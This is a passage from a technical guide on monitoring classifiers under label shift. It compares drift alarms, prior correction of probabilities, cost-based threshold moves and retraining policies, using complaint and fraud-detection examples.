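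A large violation, however, could make the alarm misleading. As shown earlier, a drop in recall from 0.90 to 0.64 would lower the flagged share by as much as the fall in complaints. The score would then grow at the same rate, and the alarm would indicate a change in the class mix when the model had got worse.

### Matching the alarm to the question

The alarms test different things, and each can be right when another is wrong. The last two columns of the table show how they respond to the two examples from the beginning. In the first, only the share of complaints changes, falling from 70 to 40 percent. In the second, recall falls from 0.60 to 0.40, but accuracy rises because positives fall from 20 to 5 percent of cases.

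| Alarm | Question | Fewer complaints, same model | Fewer positives, worse recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM on the error rate | Has the error rate risen? | alarm | no alarm |
| ADWIN on the error rate | Has the error rate changed? | alarm | alarm, for a fall |
| Test for a harmful rise in errors | Are there more errors than we agreed to tolerate? | alarm if the tolerance is below 0.06 | no alarm |
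| Test on recall and specificity | Has the model's performance on either class changed? | no alarm | alarm, with enough positives |
| Changepoint test for p | Has the share of positives changed? | alarm | alarm |

A team can reasonably use the test on recall and specificity to decide whether to investigate the model, and the test for a harmful rise in errors to decide how urgent the problem is for the people affected. The changepoint test for p can run from the first day, while the other two have to wait for labels.

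When the alarm for p fires and the recall alarm does not, a change in class mix is the likely explanation only if the recall alarm had a fair chance of detecting a drop in recall. In the second example, a window of 1,000 cases contains about 50 positives after the change, and a recall of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.07. The team should therefore note beside each alarm the smallest drop that alarm could have detected with the positives in its window.

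## Deciding whether to leave the model, move its threshold or retrain it

When the alarms and checks produce a finding, such as "fewer positives, same recall" or "recall down in two regions", the right response depends on whether the model still tells the classes apart as well as before and whether the service still meets its purpose. Label shift doesn't change how well the model tells the classes apart, but it can affect whether the service meets its purpose, because users may meet more errors and reviewers more false alarms.

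Dolin and colleagues propose two tests for medical AI that make a similar separation. In their scheme, a team that finds performance has dropped then identifies the affected patients, collects labels from them and recalibrates the model.

### Genuine degradation

A model has degraded if its scores separate positives from negatives less well than in the reference window. A fall in recall alone does not prove this, because raising the threshold also lowers recall. For example, raising the complaint classifier's threshold might lower recall from 0.90 to 0.75 and increase specificity from 0.70 to 0.87. Putting the threshold back restores the old rates. If recall instead falls to 0.64 while specificity stays at 0.70, no threshold will restore both old rates.

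One number can tell these cases apart. Suppose the raw scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

separation = z(recall) + z(specificity)

where z(q) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a fraction q below it. The original rates give 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.81 (before rounding). The rates after the threshold change give 0.68 + 1.13 = 1.81, so the model is as good as it was. With a recall of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.70, the separation is only 0.88. Real scores seldom fit the normal assumption exactly, so a team that stores its scores should compare the area under the ROC curve, or recall at the old specificity.

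The spectrum effect can also reduce separation when hard cases become more common within a class. The service then performs worse even though the model has not decayed, and retraining on new data of the same kind may not make the hard cases easier to classify.

### A fraud detector after most of the fraud has gone

Suppose a payment company has a fraud detector with a recall of 50 percent and a false positive rate of 5.6 percent. Many fraudsters give up, and the share of fraudulent payments falls from 10 to 1 percent. The remaining frauds look like the old ones.

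| Per 10,000 payments | 10 percent fraud | 1 percent fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 500 | 50 |
| Frauds missed | 500 | 50 |
| False alarms | 500 | 550 |
| Precision | 50% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The detector separates fraud from honest payments as well as before, and its accuracy has risen. But reviewers used to find fraud in one of every two cases and now find it in one of every twelve. If a caught fraud is worth more than the cost of 12 reviews, the work still pays on average. Otherwise the company loses money.

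After a large fall in p, a fixed precision target is a poor guide for setting the threshold, because meeting it can mean giving up nearly all of the recall. If the scores follow the normal pattern described above, restoring the old precision would require raising the threshold until the detector caught only about 4 of the 100 frauds.

There are several possible responses, and it makes sense to try them from the cheapest to the most expensive:

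1. Leave the model alone, and tell its users why precision has changed.
2. Correct the probabilities for the new class prior.
3. Move the threshold.
4. Refit the calibration on recent labels.
5. Retrain the model.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* recommends much the same order for medical images. The steps are to estimate the new prevalence, recalibrate the scores, set the decision rule, and then validate the result with a metric calculated at the deployment prevalence.

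### Correcting probabilities for a new class prior

As explained earlier, the odds that a case is positive are the prior odds times a ratio that label shift leaves unchanged. Dividing the new odds by the old odds cancels that ratio and leaves

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Suppose the share of positive cases, p, falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and a case has an old score of 0.50, which means odds of 1. The prior odds fall from 0.111 to 0.0204, so the case's odds are multiplied by 0.0204/0.111, or 0.184. This gives a new probability of about 0.16. Elkan (2001) proves an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and stresses that it concerns true probabilities, so it holds for scores from any method, as long as they are correct for the old prior.

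In a well-specified logistic regression, the correction only changes the intercept. For the complaint classifier, p fell from 0.70 to 0.40, so the factor is 2/7 and the intercept falls by 1.25.

With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a message probabilities of 0.5 for complaint, 0.3 for question and 0.2 for spam, and the shares of the three classes change from 50, 25 and 25 percent to 20, 50 and 30 percent. The corrected probabilities are 0.19, 0.58 and 0.23, so the most likely class changes from complaint to question.

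With two classes, the correction never changes the order of the cases, so it doesn't change the area under the ROC curve or which cases appear on a fixed-length list of those at highest risk. The Veterans Health Administration's list of the riskiest tenth of veterans would have included the same people after a correction, although their predicted risks would have been lower.

The old prior in the formula is the share of positives in the data the scores are calibrated to, which may differ from the share in the reference window. If developers trained a fraud model on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments and never corrected its scores, the old prior is 0.50. A score of 0.50 then means a probability of 0.02 when 2 percent of payments are fraudulent. Using the reference window's 10 percent as the old prior by mistake would give 0.16, about eight times too high.

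An experiment in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives an idea of the gain. They trained a small neural network on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases with different shares of the first class. They compared the uncorrected scores with scores corrected using either an estimate of p (from the iterative method described earlier) or the true p. The figures are averages over ten repetitions.

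| True share of the first class | Accuracy, uncorrected | Corrected with estimated p | Corrected with true p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The correction helps most when p has changed most. When p was 10 percent, the uncorrected network did no better than a program that always predicts the second class, which would be right 90 percent of the time.

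Sometimes retraining is impossible and a correction is the only option. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) gives the example of a bank that uses a fraud detector on a new type of credit card. The new card has too few frauds to train a model, but perhaps enough to estimate how common fraud is. Retraining may also be impossible because the original training data are gone or because the class shares change too often.

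### Moving the threshold

A team can get the same decisions without touching the scores. If it wants to flag cases whose corrected probability exceeds some target, it can solve the correction formula for the old score:

odds of the old-score threshold = odds of the target × (old prior odds / new prior odds)

When the share of positive cases falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the overall odds of a positive are multiplied by 0.184. With a target probability of 0.50, the odds given by the old score must therefore reach 1 / 0.184 = 5.4, which raises the threshold on the old scores from 0.50 to 0.84.

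In the complaint example, if the scores in each class are normal, with means 1.81 standard deviations apart, the current threshold corresponds to a calibrated probability of about 0.54 in the reference window. This is close to 0.50, the threshold that maximises accuracy. When complaints fall to 40 percent, a calibrated probability of 0.50 corresponds to 0.78 on the reference-window calibration. Moving the threshold to 0.78 gives the following results.

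| Per 1,000 messages | Reference window (p = 0.70) | Old threshold (p = 0.40) | New threshold (p = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Complaints missed | 70 | 40 | 99 |
| False alarms | 90 | 180 | 78 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The new threshold recovers about four of the six lost points without retraining. It can't recover the rest because the new mix is harder to classify. In the reference window, calling every message a complaint would have been right 70 percent of the time, but now the best single answer for every message, "not a complaint", is right only 60 percent of the time. For this separation, the highest accuracy any threshold can reach is 0.84 at p = 0.70, 0.82 at p = 0.40 and just under 0.82 at p = 0.50, where it is lowest.

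Moving the threshold raised accuracy, but the company may still be worse off, because the classifier now misses 99 complaints instead of 40. If a missed complaint costs five times as much as a false alarm, the total cost rises from 380 units to about 575.

The target should therefore come from the costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best target is

target = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed positive)

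If a missed complaint counts five times as much as a false alarm, the threshold on the corrected probability is 1/6, which corresponds to an old score of 0.41. The threshold therefore moves down from 0.54 instead of up. The classifier then misses about 23 complaints and raises 244 false alarms, for a weighted error total of about 360. This time, moving the threshold is slightly better than leaving it alone.

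Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a card company that refuses a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 in goodwill if it was honest. If the company approves the payment, it earns 2 percent of the amount if the payment was honest and loses the full amount if it was fraudulent. On these figures, refusing a $20 payment is better only if the chance of fraud is above 34 percent, but refusing a $1,000 payment is better if the chance is above about 4 percent. These targets do not depend on p, but they apply to probabilities that are right for the current p. If fraud has fallen from 10 to 1 percent since the last calibration, the 4 percent target for a $1,000 payment corresponds to an old score of 0.30, so a company that kept comparing old scores with 4 percent would refuse many honest payments.

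### What can go wrong with the correction

A small error in p does little harm, but a large one can be worse than keeping the old threshold. The next table shows how the complaint classifier performs if the true share is 0.40 and the team sets the threshold for a different share. With the old threshold, accuracy is 0.78.

| Estimated p | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
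| 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The first row uses the earlier estimate from stand-in labels. That estimate is far too high, but using it still recovers half of the possible gain. In the experiment by Saerens and colleagues, the estimated share was 14.7 percent when the true share was 10 percent, and accuracy was only 0.4 points lower than with the true share. Accuracy can hide a large loss of recall, though. At an estimated p of 0.20, accuracy is still slightly above its starting point, but the classifier now misses almost half of all complaints.

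A more serious mistake is to correct for label shift when the model has degraded. As shown earlier, the flagged share falls by the same amount whether complaints fall to 40 percent of messages or recall drops to 0.64 while p stays at 0.70. A team without labels would estimate p at 0.40 in both cases and raise the threshold. In the second case, this lowers recall further, from 0.64 to 0.41, if the scores of all complaints have moved down by the same amount. Missed complaints rise from 250 to about 416 per 1,000 messages, and accuracy falls from 0.66 to 0.55. The team should therefore check its estimate of p against a random sample of current labels before moving the threshold.

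Saerens and colleagues also describe a test of whether p has changed. It compares how likely the new data are under the old and the new shares. In their experiment, where half the training data were positive, the test was significant in all ten runs at every share other than 50 percent and in none at 50 percent. But the test assumes label shift, so a drop in recall could also make it significant.

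The formula also assumes calibrated scores. If an overconfident model's scores have log-odds twice as large as they should be, the formula moves the threshold in the complaint example only half as far as it should, and accuracy reaches 0.81 instead of 0.82. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers tend to give probabilities that are too extreme but usually rank cases correctly. He advises finding the threshold for such models by testing different values on real data.

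A team can choose the threshold using the labelled cases from the reference window. It weights each complaint by 0.57 and each other message by 2, as in the earlier split, then tries every threshold on the reweighted cases and keeps the one with the lowest cost. This method needs an estimate of p and assumes label shift, but it does not need calibration.

The average of the corrected probabilities over a window should equal the share of positives in that window. If it clearly differs from the share in a random labelled sample, either the calibration is off or the change is more than label shift.

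Heiser and colleagues build on this check with a method that adjusts all predictions until their averages match the known class shares, without assuming a particular type of shift. They prove that this lowers the average loss if the shares are exactly right, and find that it often does so even if they are only roughly right. The type of adjustment has to suit the type of loss. For example, adding a constant to every prediction always reduces the squared error but can increase the logarithmic loss. The proof covers only the average loss, so recall may not improve.

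Repeating the correction too often can cause problems. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) criticises such corrections because they improve calibration at one point in time but do not limit how much a model's reliability fluctuates. If a team re-estimates p from a few hundred cases every day, noise will change the threshold daily. One remedy is to change the threshold only when the new estimate is clearly outside the old one's margin of error. Another is to make many small changes. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* proposes updating the estimate of p after every case, and reports better estimates than the leading maximum-likelihood methods on two standard image datasets.

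### What retraining does when only the class shares have changed

A model retrained on recent data learns the new p. If positives have become rarer, its scores will be lower and it will flag fewer cases at a threshold of 0.50. In the complaint example, a retrained model with the same separation would have an accuracy of about 0.82, compared with the old model's 0.78. The whole gain comes from the change in the implied threshold, so moving the old model's threshold would produce the same gain, though a team comparing the two accuracies would probably conclude that retraining had worked.

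Elkan explains why a classifier often learns little more when the class shares in its training data are changed. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so the change affects only its estimate of the shares. The change also has little effect on how a decision tree grows. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and then making decisions from the estimated probabilities.

Under label shift, one disadvantage of retraining on a recent window is that it may contain few positives. If fraud falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, 20,000 payments contain 200 frauds instead of 2,000. A recent window also leaves out older frauds, which are still good examples because frauds look the same as before. Elkan warns that if all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a common decision tree method, often prunes the tree to a single node that gives every case the common label. Li's models of reoffending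 had a similar problem when positives were scarce.

Second, p may revert. If the company sells another faulty product and complaints return to 70 percent of messages, the retrained model would have an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the old one. The team can undo a correction or a threshold move in minutes, but to undo retraining it would have to retrain again or reinstate the old model.

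Third, retraining makes the monitoring record harder to read. Recall on the dashboard drops from 0.90 to 0.75 on the day of the release, only because the new model requires stronger evidence to flag a message. The team needs a new reference window and will find it harder to notice a small real decline around that date.

Shankar and colleagues warned of this kind of mistake in their taxi study. Adding recent cases to the old training data does less harm, since more data can improve a model under any conditions. But the team should then weight the classes or correct the scores, because the share of positive cases in the combined data will match neither period.

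### When retraining is right

Retraining is the right response to concept drift, once the earlier checks have ruled out the other explanations. If customers have begun to phrase their complaints politely, the model has to be trained on polite complaints to recognise them.

Several conditions should hold before a team retrains:

- The labels and inputs are sound. If the cause is a fault such as the music service's broken database join, the team should repair it, because a model trained on the faulty records would learn the fault.
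- There are enough new positives to learn from, and enough left over to test the result.
- The change is likely to last longer than it takes to collect labels, train and release a model.
- The new model beats the old one on recent cases after the team has set the best threshold for both.

The diabetes study described earlier showed how easy the last condition is to overlook. Unless the team tunes both thresholds, nearly any retrained model will look better after a large change in p.

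Retraining can also be justified when the model has not degraded. In the fraud example, a detector with a separation of 1.59 may not be good enough when one payment in a hundred is fraudulent. The company may need a better model with new inputs, or cheaper reviews. It should then judge the project as building a better product, since fresh data alone will not help much.

### Studies of when to retrain

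Research on retraining mostly concerns its cost and timing. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) add up the errors a model makes in each period and the cost of each retraining. They express the retraining cost as a ratio, α, so an α of 0.9 means that one retraining costs as much as misclassifying 90 percent of the cases in a period.

One method uses a short history of past models to estimate how the error rate depends on when a model was trained and how old it is. It forecasts the errors of the current model and of future models, with a margin of uncertainty. It retrains if doing so would lower the total cost at the pessimistic end of the forecast.

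The method had the lowest combined cost on six of the seven data sets tested, five of which were real and two synthetic. CARA, an earlier cost-aware method, was slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. The electricity market results show the trade-off.

| Method | Retrainings (α = 0.9) | Total cost (α = 0.9) | Retrainings (α = 0.1) | Total cost (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm at the 5 percent level | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
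| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best possible schedule | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The alarm triggers the same number of retrainings at either price, because it takes no account of cost.

Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α / L)

where T is the number of periods and L is the largest difference in error rate between models trained on consecutive periods. With 12 monthly decisions, an α of 0.9 and an L of half a percentage point, the limit is below zero, so the team should not retrain at all. If a team has already corrected the threshold for label shift, consecutive models should perform almost equally well, L will be small, and the formula will usually advise against retraining.

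But their study does not separate label shift from concept drift. It forecasts the overall error rate, and its two synthetic data sets contain covariate shift and concept drift but no case of label shift alone. In the complaint example, the method would compare an error rate of 0.18 for a retrained model with 0.22 for the old one, and it could recommend retraining even though moving the threshold would give the same gain without the cost.

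Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, give the system more choices. Their framework retrains only if three conditions hold:

1. A detector has reported drift.
2. At least 70 percent of the cases in the training window have labels.
3. Accuracy has fallen by at least a set amount, such as five points, from its level before the drift.

If there are signs of drift but one of the other conditions fails, the framework alerts the staff and keeps the current model. A new model first handles a fifth of the cases and then all of them, while the old one runs in the background for comparison. If the new model does clearly worse or the inputs look corrupted, the framework restores the old model.

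They compared the framework with six other policies on 13 streams of data, with labels arriving 800 cases late. When one retraining cost as much as one error, either scheduled retraining or retraining after every alarm came first, or tied for first, on all 13. The framework beat both of these policies and doing nothing on four streams, but only when the cost of retraining fell within a certain range. For data about forest cover, that range was 146 to 1,706 errors per retraining. Removing the trial period for new models, and with it the option to restore the old one, improved the framework's results on 11 of the 13 streams when the cost of retraining was low.

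The framework avoided many unnecessary retrainings. In 30 runs on a stream with one sudden, artificial drift, it retrained 60 times before the drift, while the policy that retrained at every alarm did so 510 times.

Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish label shift from "drift", which they define as a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Their conditions for retraining don't keep the two apart, because the third uses overall accuracy, which label shift can also lower. The complaint classifier lost six points of accuracy through label shift alone, so under a five-point limit it would be retrained. The new model would then beat the old one in the trial, because nobody had moved the old model's threshold.

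The framework also rejects any new model that is less accurate than always predicting the most common class, which could cause trouble when positives are rare. In the fraud example, always predicting the most common class has an accuracy of 0.99 and the detector has 0.94, so the framework would reject any similarly accurate replacement. The researchers acknowledge that their results could change if one kind of error mattered more than the other.

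Retraining in response to alarms can also waste a limited number of retrainings. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three policies in 3,933 simulated runs: retraining on a schedule, when the error rate passed a threshold, and when the drift detector ADWIN raised an alarm. The runs allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings and included a delay before each new model took effect. If the model did not learn between retrainings, the schedule beat both other policies after sudden or gradual drift, by roughly 9 to 16 points of accuracy on the synthetic data. The other two beat the schedule only when the old conditions kept returning. If the model learned a little from every labelled case, no policy was noticeably better than never retraining.

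Dasari also tried to use 590,000 card transactions, 3.5 percent of them fraudulent. Nearly half of the inputs had shifted, but the model's performance had not consistently fallen, so the data were unsuitable for the study. Because there were few frauds, the error rate was so erratic that ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. The study simulates drift by changing the rule that generates the labels, so it does not isolate label shift either.

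The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of policy. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli and Ji (2026) trained a program to decide when to update a model that predicts flight delays. About 17.5 percent of the flights were delayed. When they rewarded the program for improving accuracy, it made about 169 updates and the model's F1 was 0.18. When they rewarded it for improving F1, it made about 8 updates and the model's F1 was 0.23.

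This difference is striking, but it is weak evidence that F1 is the right reward. The model's balanced accuracy was about 0.51 under every policy that updated it, which is hardly better than guessing. A program that flagged every flight would have an F1 of about 0.30 over the whole stream. Accuracy and F1 also change with p. If more flights are delayed in the week after an update, F1 will tend to rise, and the program may count the rise as a benefit of the update. A reward based on recall and specificity would avoid this.

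### From finding to action

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| p has changed, recall and specificity have held, and the errors cost no more than the team can accept | Leave the model alone and report p next to the metric. |
| p has changed, the rates have held, and people use the probabilities directly, for example to set prices | Correct the probabilities, then check that their average matches a labelled sample. |
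| p has changed, the rates have held, and the errors now cost too much | Set the threshold from the costs and the corrected probabilities. |
| As above, but no threshold makes the service worthwhile | Change the service, or develop a better model with new inputs. |
| One rate has fallen and the other has risen, with the same separation | Look for a changed threshold or score scale and restore it. |
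| Recall has fallen overall but held within each kind of case | Collect more examples of the hard kind and consider treating it separately. |
| A rate has fallen because of faulty inputs or labels | Repair the data and keep the faulty records out of training. |
| A rate has fallen within a kind of case, and there are enough sound labels | Retrain, and compare the new model with the old one at the best threshold for each. |
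| As above, but with too few labels | Label a random sample, warn the users, and send the affected cases to staff in the meantime. |
| The share of flagged cases has changed, but there are no recent labels | Label a random sample before changing anything. |

More than one row can apply at once. If complaints have become rarer and customers have also changed how they phrase them, the team should move the threshold first, because that takes effect immediately, and then retrain when it has enough labelled examples of the new wording.
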